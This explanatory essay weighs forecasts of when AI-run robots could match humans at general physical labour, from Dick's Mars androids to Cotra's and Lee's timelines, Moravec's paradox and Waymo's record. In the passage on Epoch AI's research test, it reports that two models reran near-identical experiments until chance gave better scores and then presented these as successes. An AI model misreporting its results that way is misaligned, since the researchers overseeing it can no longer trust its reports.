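# Will AI Match Humans at General Physical Labour? The Question of Androids Working on Mars

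## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In science fiction an android is an artificial person, usually built to work. The idea is older than the genre. In 1834 Mark Drinkwater published a utopia in verse in which machines "in the form of man" do all the heavy labour, according to *Androids*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Whether and when artificial intelligence (AI) could run such a worker is now a practical question, and informed people disagree by decades.

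Philip K. Dick set the idea on Mars in his novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968). War has poisoned the Earth, and United Nations law gives everyone who emigrates to a colony world an android of their chosen subtype. A television advertisement offers the androids as body servants or "tireless field hands", and a settler on Mars tells an interviewer how reassuring it is to have a servant she can depend on. The same advertisement praises the slave-owning American South, and Street (2020), in *Do Androids Dream of Black Sheep?*, reads the novel partly as a slave narrative. Slave owners could order a person to do anything a person can do, and the advertisement leads settlers to expect the same range from an android.

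That picture rests on several assumptions. The same worker can do any job. The subtypes vary, but one of the androids who escape to Earth has worked as a pharmacist and another sings opera. The owner gives orders in ordinary speech and doesn't have to program anything. The android has human hands, so it can use every tool, door and valve made for people. It doesn't tire. It also works without a support crew, since the settler who praises her servant has no technician nearby to maintain it.

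Dick also makes his androids out of flesh, which lets him avoid most of the engineering problems. They breathe, they have blood and nerves, and they die after about four years because their makers never worked out how to renew their cells. Organic androids are normal in the genre. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains that "android" usually means an artificial human of organic substance, although Dick uses "android" and "robot" interchangeably. Even Karel Čapek, the playwright who first used the word "robot", imagined his robots growing in vats. A humanoid robot, by contrast, is a real machine of roughly human shape, with motors, gears, metal and a battery. It needs no air, which would help on Mars, but its worn gears don't repair themselves the way cut skin does.

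### Four levels of work

General labour capability means the ability to do any work a human worker could be asked to do, including unfamiliar physical work, as well as a competent human would. A machine need not match the best surgeon or the best welder. The main difficulty is the range of work. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), a study of which occupations robots could affect, sorts what robots do into 16 capabilities in eight domains. These include doing work that depends on controlled force, physically helping a person, and monitoring and repairing themselves. An ordinary caretaker may need most of the 16 in a single morning.

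A single yes or no can't cover that much, so it helps to split the work into four levels.

1. **Desk work**, such as drafting a report. Nothing physical happens, and a bad draft costs little more than a second draft.
2. **Trained physical tasks in prepared places**, such as sorting parcels on a fixed line. The employer controls the lighting, the height of the belt and the range of parcels, and the robot's makers can rehearse the job for months.
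3. **Unfamiliar physical tasks in unfamiliar places after brief instruction**, such as repairing an unfamiliar pump in a stranger's cellar. The robot has to get down the stairs, find the pump, see how it comes apart, free a seized bolt without shearing it, and recognise when the repair has worked.
4. **Months of level-3 work in a hostile place with no human help on site**, such as keeping a Martian life-support plant running for two years. The robot repairs whatever breaks, itself included, and people may die if it fails.

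These levels grade jobs, while most published scales grade machines, so their level numbers can't be converted to these. *A Survey* (2025), a review of how robots learn in simulators, ranks robots by their autonomy, the difficulty of their tasks, the environments they can handle and their understanding of social situations. The familiar levels for self-driving cars describe only how the driver and the machine divide the driving. A machine doesn't have to pass through the four levels in order. For example, a parcel-sorting arm and a chatbot that drafts reports can each do a job that the other can't.

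Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are strong at level 1 as of December 2026. METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures them by how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks they can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives this time as about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the last with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May the figure had reached 16 hours, or two working days, with Claude Mythos Preview. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the model succeeds half the time on tasks of this length, and that every task is software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty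 and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress has continued since and that the models are getting harder to measure. The models do less well at messier office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage much shorter tasks in daily work than on benchmarks. So level 1 has gaps, though they are shrinking, and none of these measurements covers physical tasks.

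### The vocabulary of robotics

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines **autonomy** as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators. It places current robots, including humanoids, somewhere between rigid factory automation and fully general artificial agents.

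*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes autonomy, which is how far a system acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it performs. A robot vacuum cleaner is highly autonomous but has only one modest skill. A surgical robot makes very fine movements with almost no autonomy, because a surgeon steers it.

**Teleoperation** is steering a robot from a distance. It matters when assessing home robots because a remote operator can supply the judgement that the machine lacks. The company 1X sells its humanoid, NEO, with remote supervision by a company expert for chores that the robot cannot yet do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of where robots now work, also cites a press assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. A customer who wants laundry folded may not care whether the robot or an operator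 made the decisions. The difference matters very much for level 4, because a radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, which is too long for an operator on Earth to guide a slipping wrench.

**Manipulation** is the handling of objects, such as grasping, inserting, folding and using tools. In the cellar, walking to the pump is locomotion, and most of the work after that is manipulation. People tend to underestimate how hard it is because their hands do it without conscious effort. Threading a nut onto a bolt takes a light grip, a sense of when the threads have caught, and a quick correction if they cross.

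Robots acquire such skills in two main ways. In **imitation learning**, developers train the robot to reproduce movements that a person has demonstrated. The demonstrations are often recordings of people teleoperating the robot, so teleoperation is a source of training data as well as a stopgap. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) cites folding laundry and picking up objects to clean a room as skills that robots have learned this way. In **reinforcement learning**, the robot learns by trial and error against a measure of success. To learn to push a plug into a socket, for example, the robot tries many slightly different movements. The training program scores each attempt by whether the plug went in, then adjusts the robot's controller to make higher-scoring movements more likely. This method requires a score that a computer can calculate and a great many attempts, which is a problem when a failed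 attempt can damage equipment. Developers can use both methods on top of a **robot foundation model**, a large model that they first train on broad data and then adapt to control robots on many tasks.

The remaining term is **transfer**, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Transfer is most of the difference between level 2 and level 3. A parcel line changes little from day to day, so a robot there can rely on what it practised in training, but the stranger's cellar will not have been part of that training. In mid-2025 *Embodied AI Agents* judged that skills learned from demonstrations often worked only in settings similar to those in the training data. How far that has changed since is one of the main disputes between optimists and sceptics.

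### Why one successful video is weak evidence

Much of what the public knows about humanoid robots comes from short videos of a robot doing something impressive. Such a video shows that the robot did the task once, but each of the four levels concerns how often a robot succeeds and over what range of conditions.

A robot that succeeds at a chore one time in ten has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, and one success is enough for a film. The viewer usually can't tell how many attempts came before, whether the robot had practised in the same kitchen, or whether someone out of shot was teleoperating it.

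A better test fixes the conditions in advance and counts the failures. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a test that the robot maker Figure AI ran on its own robots in 30 homes they had not seen before. The company reports that the robots completed 56% of whole tasks, counting any run in which a person had to step in for safety as a failure. A company's test of its own product calls for some caution, but the result is still far more useful than any film. It measures transfer to new places, which is part of what level 3 requires. A household would expect a much higher success rate from a paid cleaner.

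Longer jobs make the problem worse. A **long-horizon task** is a job made of many dependent steps, lasting from several minutes to days. If a repair has 100 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct a mistake, it finishes the repair about 37% of the time. In the Martian plant, ten repairs a day for two years is 7,300 repairs, and even if 99.9% of them succeed, about seven fail. The plant survives only if the robot notices and fixes all seven, and a film of one perfect repair is almost no evidence of whether it can.

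Some researchers have built this concern into their scales. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) grades robots from T0 to T5 by how well the evidence supports trusting them. A robot with a highly general model can still be graded T1 or T2 if its monitoring, fallback plans or evidence are inadequate, while a narrow industrial machine that its makers have tested thoroughly can support a claim of T4.

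### Possible, first achieved, widespread

People who argue about androids on Mars are often answering different questions. Some ask whether such a machine could exist, others whether a laboratory will soon have one, and others whether ordinary households or colonies will own them.

Whether AI can ever match humans at general physical labour is a question about physics and engineering, separate from when it might happen. Human workers are the obvious evidence that it can, since they are physical systems that do the work, but they show only that some arrangement of matter can do it. Dick's androids are flesh and blood, so they closely resemble human workers. A machine of motors and metal might need to do the work differently, and might be better at some jobs and worse at others.

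The question of when a machine will first do it concerns a single success, at any price, even if a team of engineers spent years preparing for it. The answer still depends on the level. The first robot to repair an unfamiliar pump could arrive long before the first that anyone would trust with a life-support plant, if only because a two-year job takes two years to demonstrate.

When such machines will be cheap and common depends on factories, prices, repairs and regulation as well as on AI. In some desk work, AI can already do a task but costs more than a human for the same result. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human get the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend very roughly $2,500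 for each 1% gain in speed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best of six models found real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, yet the six models' horizons ran only from $0 to $3,300. Newer models may well do better. Physical labour adds the cost of building every robot, whereas copying a program costs almost nothing.

Forecasts mix these questions too, and some survey definitions require machines to be cheaper than human workers as well as able to do the work. Dick's novel describes the last stage. Its androids are crude in the 1970s, and by 1990 there is one for every emigrant. A real Mars base could make do with only a handful of machines, and it could pay a great deal for each, because a human worker there needs air, water, food and probably a flight home.

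## The case that robots able to do general work are about ten years away or less

Ajeya Cotra of METR, the group that times AI models on software tasks, has made one of the most demanding forecasts in this debate, because it concerns a whole economy of machines running without human help. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra proposed a milestone to replace the argument over whether "artificial general intelligence" has already arrived. **Self-sufficient AI** means AI systems, together with the mines, factories, power plants and robots they run, that could survive and keep growing in number without any human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everyone, the machines would keep the power stations going, repair whatever broke, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into new chips.

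In January 2026 Cotra thought this plausible within 5 to 10 years. She was firmer in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, where she called it more likely than not within ten years, and possibly sooner. Lee thinks that timeline unlikely.

Self-sufficiency differs from general labour capability, because an economy of machines needs no nurses or hairdressers and could divide its work among many specialised bodies. But running a mine with nobody to call when the drill jams is level-4 work, and such an economy would have many sites like that. Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a late milestone and expects weaker ones first, such as an AI population that depends on only a few thousand people. So if machines become self-sufficient within ten years, a robot that can repair an unfamiliar pump should arrive earlier.

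### Why Cotra expects it so soon

Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots still aren't very useful. Cotra suspects the main reason is poor cognition rather than poor bodies, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If a better model can make existing robots useful, useful robots could arrive sooner, because nobody would have to invent a new body first and manufacturers could install the model on every compatible robot they have sold.

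Teleoperation gives Cotra some support. A November 2026 Economist article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times, describes a "data factory" in Shanghai where the robot maker AgiBot has people steer robots through tasks in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. When a task goes well there, the robot's body is evidently good enough for it once a person supplies the judgement. But jobs in a mock shop may be much easier than freeing a seized bolt, and Cotra accepts that robots' thumbs may lack dexterity and their hands may feel too little.

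She also expects the hard physical skills to arrive together. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with different methods. Models then learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, after companies trained them on a very broad range of material. Cotra thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. Machines took over single tasks from the 1700s onwards, and self-driving cars are more general than factory robots but can still only drive. General-purpose robots would be the next step.

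The argument depends heavily on this premise. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chip-making relies on many thousands of components, and that companies may have little incentive to train a robot for every obscure job in the supply chain. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will do most of those jobs, so nobody will have to automate them one at a time.

The comparison with language models is weak on data, because people had already written the text those models learned from, while no comparable record exists of what hands do and feel. AgiBot's head of European operations told The Economist that every robotics company has faced a big shortage of data. Companies are now paying to produce it. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors while they work, and sometimes offers to pay their entire salary. One Californian robotics executive estimates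 that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube accumulates video. If that is right, the shortage may be temporary, though companies would first have to deploy that many robots.

Another part of the argument is that using robots to expand chip-making would be very profitable. AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and Cotra expects demand to exceed its production within a year or two. She also applies the profit argument to tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers never write down, such as which setting keeps a particular machine running properly. Because automating these workers' jobs is profitable, she expects companies to train AI on them by reinforcement learning.

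Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work. The last few jobs pose a different problem. Companies will try to automate most of the work because it is profitable, but a company that has automated 99% of a mine may gain very little by replacing the last few miners. Self-sufficiency requires replacing them too, so Cotra's argument needs robots so general that automating the leftover jobs costs almost nothing extra.

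Training will never cover every job, so her argument also relies on general intelligence in AI. A sufficiently capable AI given an unfamiliar job would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. A robot that could do this quickly would be most of the way to level 3.

Cotra's own forecasting record has some bearing on this. In August, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed ten predictions she had made in January about what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Across all her categories, AI was reaching the milestones about 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Video games interest her because they show how well a model learns something new while doing it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours.

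Real-world logistics and video were the least impressive categories, and logistics was only roughly on schedule. She couldn't tell whether an AI agent could yet organise a child's birthday party from start to finish. A wedding for 100 guests was clearly still out of reach, and she expects poor reliability and judgement to be serious obstacles to that. A repair robot also needs to be reliable and have good judgement.

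### A route that bypasses robots

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient through tiny, semi-biological machines that copy themselves, rather than through robots. AI systems far more intelligent than any human could direct people and robots in biology laboratories to produce them. These machines would be more like Čapek's vat-grown robots than the humanoids now on sale. The approach is attractive because living cells already repair and reproduce themselves.

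Cotra finds it hard to argue that the probability of this is very low, but there is little evidence that it is high either. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho object that predictions of nanotechnology from automated research often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build. They want forecasters to work through the engineering and state what they assume the AI can do. Cotra didn't attempt that in the debate. She also didn't say how much of her ten-year forecast comes from this route, so her probability for robots alone could be lower than "more likely than not".

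### Robot builders who expect it soon

Some people who build robots are at least as optimistic, though they all gain if investors and customers believe them. Sergey Levine is a professor at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a company that makes robot foundation models. In a 2025 interview, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him for a date by which a robot could run a household on its own. Levine had in mind a robot that takes one set of standing instructions (dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays, a weekly question about the shopping) and follows them for six months or a year. He resisted naming a year, then settled on five years as "a good median", or about 2030.

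Patel took this to imply that robots would be able to do most blue-collar work by then. Levine said he wasn't prepared to estimate what share of physical labour robots could do, and he expected a robot and a person working together to do much better than either alone. His housekeeping robot would need more transfer than any level-2 machine, since every home is different. But it would have months to learn one house, whereas a repair robot would have only an afternoon in a stranger's cellar.

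Levine thinks the more important date is when a "flywheel" starts to turn. Once a robot does one useful job competently for real customers, it improves with experience and people trust it with more. For example, a robot that starts by making coffee could eventually run the coffee shop. In 2025 he hoped that something useful would be out in the world within one or two years. Tau Robotics now charges customers $60 an hour for cleaning and brings a humanoid to do it, which would fit his hope if the robot does most of the cleaning itself.

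Patel asked why robots wouldn't take as long as self-driving cars, which Google began working on in 2009. Part of Levine's answer is that machine perception is far better now. He also thinks that mistakes can be fixed in much household work. A robot can botch a fold in a T-shirt, notice, correct it and learn from it, whereas a driving mistake can be disastrous. His third reason is that current models have enough common sense to guess what happens on a slippery floor without having to fall first. These are good reasons to expect faster progress in homes, but the one about fixing mistakes doesn't apply to a Martian life-support plant.

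Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble other robots like itself in less than two years. He argued in The Economist that as soon as a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, it will already have access to AI that can chain them into complex tasks. Reliability is much of the difficulty, because small error rates compound over a long assembly. Assembly is also only the last step of production. A robot that bolts together finished parts in a prepared factory is doing level-2 work, and people may still have to make the motors, the chips and the metal. Even if Gajewski is right about his date, Cotra's may not be much closer.

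Elon Musk's company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Musk claims such machines will bring an age of "amazing abundance". As The Economist reports it, the claim includes no date or specific task, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

### Whether AI can speed up the research

Cotra's timeline depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research. In another essay on Planned Obsolescence, she describes how this might happen by asking how a sector's output would change if all the humans stopped working.

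- At **adequacy**, the machines left behind could just barely keep producing something. Farming is nowhere near this point, since tractors without people would simply stand there.
- At **parity**, removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people.
- At **supremacy**, output would rise if the people left, as it would in chess.

She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more, for a total of about five years. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, the physical work would mainly be deploying the AI and manufacturing enough machines for it to control. That leaves roughly another five years for the physical work.

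The best evidence that the process has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on his blog, thezvi. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident of this. Outsiders can't check much of the assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

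Smaller measurements support the same conclusion. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

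AI does much worse when it has to do the whole job alone. In a test reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and asked them to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method produced no gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, then presented the results as successes. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which appeared to remember the human paper from their training, still didn't fully match the human method.

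That comparison used one human paper, but a second test found similar weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a Princeton-based team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

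METR's finding is compatible with Epoch's because METR studied people working with AI, while Epoch studied AI working alone. METR's report also covers internal models newer than the two that failed Epoch's main test. Together, the findings suggest that AI already makes research teams considerably faster but can't yet replace them. Cotra's later steps require AI to replace them. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast, so AI's failure in October 2026 is weak evidence about what it will be able to do in 2028. Ramez Naam is more sceptical about where this leads. He calculates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong.

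### Physical trials take real time

All of those measurements concern software. A robotics team also has to wait for robots to move, which limits how much AI can speed up its work. Suppose a two-year project spends half its time on physical trials, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project still takes about 13 months, and no AI could bring it under a year without shortening the trials. If trials take up only a fifth of the original time, the project takes under seven months.

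So it matters how far developers can reduce the number of real-world trials. Simulation is the fastest way, since a computer can run through huge numbers of attempts in seconds. Its weakness is what Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot trained in simulation performs well until it meets something the simulation left out, such as a kerb or a small child. Developers are turning to world models, which generate scenes as a kind of interactive video and prepare robots better for odd situations. The Economist notes that these also struggle outside their training data, so someone still has to collect experience from the real world.

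Developers can collect robot experience in parallel, so ten thousand robots working for one hour produce more than a year of it. They can also get more from each trial. While developing the model π0.5, Levine's team found that once the robot was good enough, they could improve it just by standing next to it and telling it what to do next. Cotra expects AI that learns from far less data, which would help most.

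Wear testing is harder to speed up. The robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, day and night, that test takes about 230 days. A faster rig would shorten it, but more rigs or a better AI model wouldn't. The speed-up argument therefore depends on Cotra's view that robots' brains are the bottleneck. If robots mostly lack good hands and durable joints instead, faster AI research deals with only the smaller problem.

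### Claims that evidence can test

That view is among the easier ones to check, because a skilled operator could attempt an unfamiliar repair by remotely controlling a current humanoid. If the operator succeeds, the robot's body was good enough for that job. Failure is harder to interpret, because a poor camera or a slow connection could also cause it, but repeated failure with good remote-control equipment would count against Cotra's view. She would like to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving, and to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million.

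Researchers can test whether hard skills arrive together by training one model on more and more kinds of physical work and measuring how well it does kinds it wasn't trained on. Cotra is watching general-purpose systems such as Google DeepMind's, whose robots have coped with slight disturbances in their surroundings. If that technology stagnated over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

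If profit drives companies to automate physical work, AI systems should come to depend on fewer people. Cotra guesses that they now depend on the work of tens of millions, and she wants someone to map chip and power production step by step and record which steps people still do. If she is right about the next ten years, the number of people should already be falling in the first few. A fair test of learning by trial and error would be to give a robot a job outside its training, a manual and a limited supply of spare parts, then count how many parts it uses up.

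The route through self-copying biological machines is much harder to test, because it depends on what could be invented by an AI far more intelligent than any human, and nobody has such an AI to experiment with.

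## The case that such robots are decades away

Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI could plausibly arrive in 20 years at the earliest. In his debate with Cotra, he put the chance that it arrives within 20 years at under 10%, and the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%. His median was 50 years, or about 2076. He finds it hard to put numbers on this, and describes his view as a strong intuition from years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI (2026), gives a looser estimate for humanoid robots alone of many years, maybe even decades, before they overcome their main problems.

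Lee expects that someone will first have to build a prototype with all the abilities of a human worker, and he doesn't think today's humanoids are anywhere near that. He then expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from the prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Subtracting that from his median forecast would put the prototype at roughly 2056 to 2066. Lee never gave a date for the prototype himself, but this rough estimate suggests that he expects the first fully capable robot long after Cotra expects a whole economy of them.

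Lee gives some chance to "never" because machines may not be able to match biology. Aircraft outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. The human body may be similarly hard to match, since steel and plastic don't heal after a cut as a finger does. But he thinks enough clever AI would probably find a way, though perhaps only with a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

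### Moravec's paradox

The best-known reason to expect a long wait for the prototype is **Moravec's paradox**, the observation that tasks hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had seen this in the laboratory. His *Robots That Rove* (1984) recalls that the first AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people almost at the first attempt. When researchers then connected more powerful computers to cameras and mechanical arms, the systems only sometimes managed to find and grab a block, even with nothing in view but bright blocks on a dark table. The Stanford Cart, a mobile robot of the 1970s, stopped to compute for about 15 minutes before each metre and took five hours to cross a large room.

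In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that computers can match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. He explained this by evolution. Animals have moved around and sensed their surroundings for up to a billion years, and natural selection has refined those skills throughout. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. People find reasoning harder than grasping a cup because evolution has made them much better at grasping.

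A skill's age can't be the whole explanation, because communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) therefore adds the condition that selection must also have strongly rewarded being better at the skill. Where it has done so for a long time, almost everyone should be good, so he suggests that a small gap between the best people and the average is a rough sign of such selection. Mathematicians differ enormously in how much they discover, so Erdil expects machines to take over abstract research early. He also expects early automation of software engineering, which offers plenty of training data, and thinks the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons will be automated later.

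Two years later, the order Erdil predicted has held. Language models can now complete some programming tasks that take a person two days, and no robot works as a plumber. But this wasn't a severe test, because in December 2024 models could already write programs and robots couldn't mend pipes, so Erdil was partly predicting that a trend would continue.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox exists. He argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers leave these out because they find them boring or hopeless, so the tasks that remain are the ones that fit the paradox. Narayanan also thinks open-ended reasoning is much harder for AI than Moravec supposed, though this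 argument has weakened as models have taken on longer pieces of research. His point about sampling still stands, but it is a stronger objection to a general law about which tasks are hard for AI than to the observation that manipulation has lagged behind language.

His better objection is that the paradox is a poor guide to timing. People used to cite computer vision as a standard example of it. Around 2012, AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects when researchers ran neural networks on graphics processors. The main ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Anyone who had relied on the paradox in 2011 would have expected a long wait and been wrong within two years. Narayanan thinks people who feel safe from sudden progress in robotics are making the same mistake.

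Erdil's article also gives a reason to think the barrier can be overcome. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes, while the connections in a brain hold something like 100 terabytes, so genes can't store finished hand skills. They can only specify the brain's design and how it learns, and every child then has to practise. Engineers therefore need a learning method as good as the brain's, or enough data to compensate for a worse one, but they don't have to recover a billion years of stored experience.

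Robots have had very little data to learn from. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large model of text and images. The largest equivalent robot dataset at the time came to about one year. At that rate, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away, but 10,000 robots working day and night would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. The data would also have to be varied, since a robot won't learn much about pumps from sorting parcels. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually but gives no date.

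Moravec did give a date. According to the publisher's description of *Mind Children*, which the Social Science Research Council reproduces, he expected machines to equal people within forty years, both in reasoning and in perceiving and changing their surroundings. That means about 2028, even earlier than Cotra's date. He evidently thought engineers would overcome the difficulty of physical skill. The paradox supports Lee's view of the order in which machines acquire skills, but it barely supports the 50 years.

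### From a first success to a common machine

Lee's view of the years after the prototype has stronger support. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on people confusing different kinds of progress. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype comes and goes much faster. A well-engineered product typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, even if it is software, which costs nothing to copy. A technology takes over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy.

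Brooks's software example is Linux, the free operating system. Development began in 1991, and within five years every computer science graduate student had heard of it, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware is slower because it also needs factories, suppliers and people to look after customers. Brooks has experience of this, since a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He also has a commercial interest, because another of his companies sells warehouse robots that aren't humanoid.

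Lee's favourite example is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see the robots. They seemed to work very well, and he wrote that they were about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering work needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the human labour of maintaining them, and thin profit margins. Brooks counts at least three people in every delivery by robots of this kind: someone who puts the food in, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who stands by in case something goes wrong.

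The example shows that a working robot can spread slowly even when it needs no major invention. It is weaker evidence about robots that would earn a lot of money. Clara Collier, the moderator, pointed out that there is much more incentive to automate a chip factory than to automate lunch.

A humanoid has many more parts that can wear out than a box on wheels. Lee imagines one that works for a week until a motor in its elbow grinds down, and then has to go back to the factory. Such a robot wouldn't be worth buying, however intelligent it was. A human body with the right inputs can work for 10, 20 or 30 years.

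Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes quite predictable once it gets going, but said repair costs don't follow the same curve. If each robot lasts only a week, the number at work stays tiny however many the factories produce. A manufacturer that makes 10,000 robots this year and doubles production annually will have made 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 16. Both fall within Lee's 10 to 20 years, so he and Cotra hardly disagree about how fast good robots could multiply. They disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to start counting from. Cotra thinks they may be, given better AI, and Lee thinks they aren't.

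Mass production matters less for a Mars base than for households, since a base could use a dozen hand-built robots long before any household could afford one. But those robots would have to be reliable, and companies usually find out what breaks by running many machines for years.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

Both sides cite self-driving cars, which have the longest record of any machine that has to operate in public. Brooks first attended a talk about one in 1987, which showed it driving on a motorway outside Munich. Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009, and in 2012 Brooks rode safely in one of its cars on Highway 101 in California. A driverless taxi service did not open to the public until 2020, and then only in Phoenix, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS),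 a research body.

For much of that time, success seemed close. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly. People tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%, which allows only a hundredth as many failures, but the date turned out to be very hard to predict.

Waymo's robotaxi service now operates on a large scale. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) gives a total for all cities of more than half a million a week.

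The cars also crash less often than human drivers. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same places. Crashes serious enough to report to the police were 71% rarer in Los Angeles but only 35% rarer in San Francisco. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, compared with human figures that exclude freeways.

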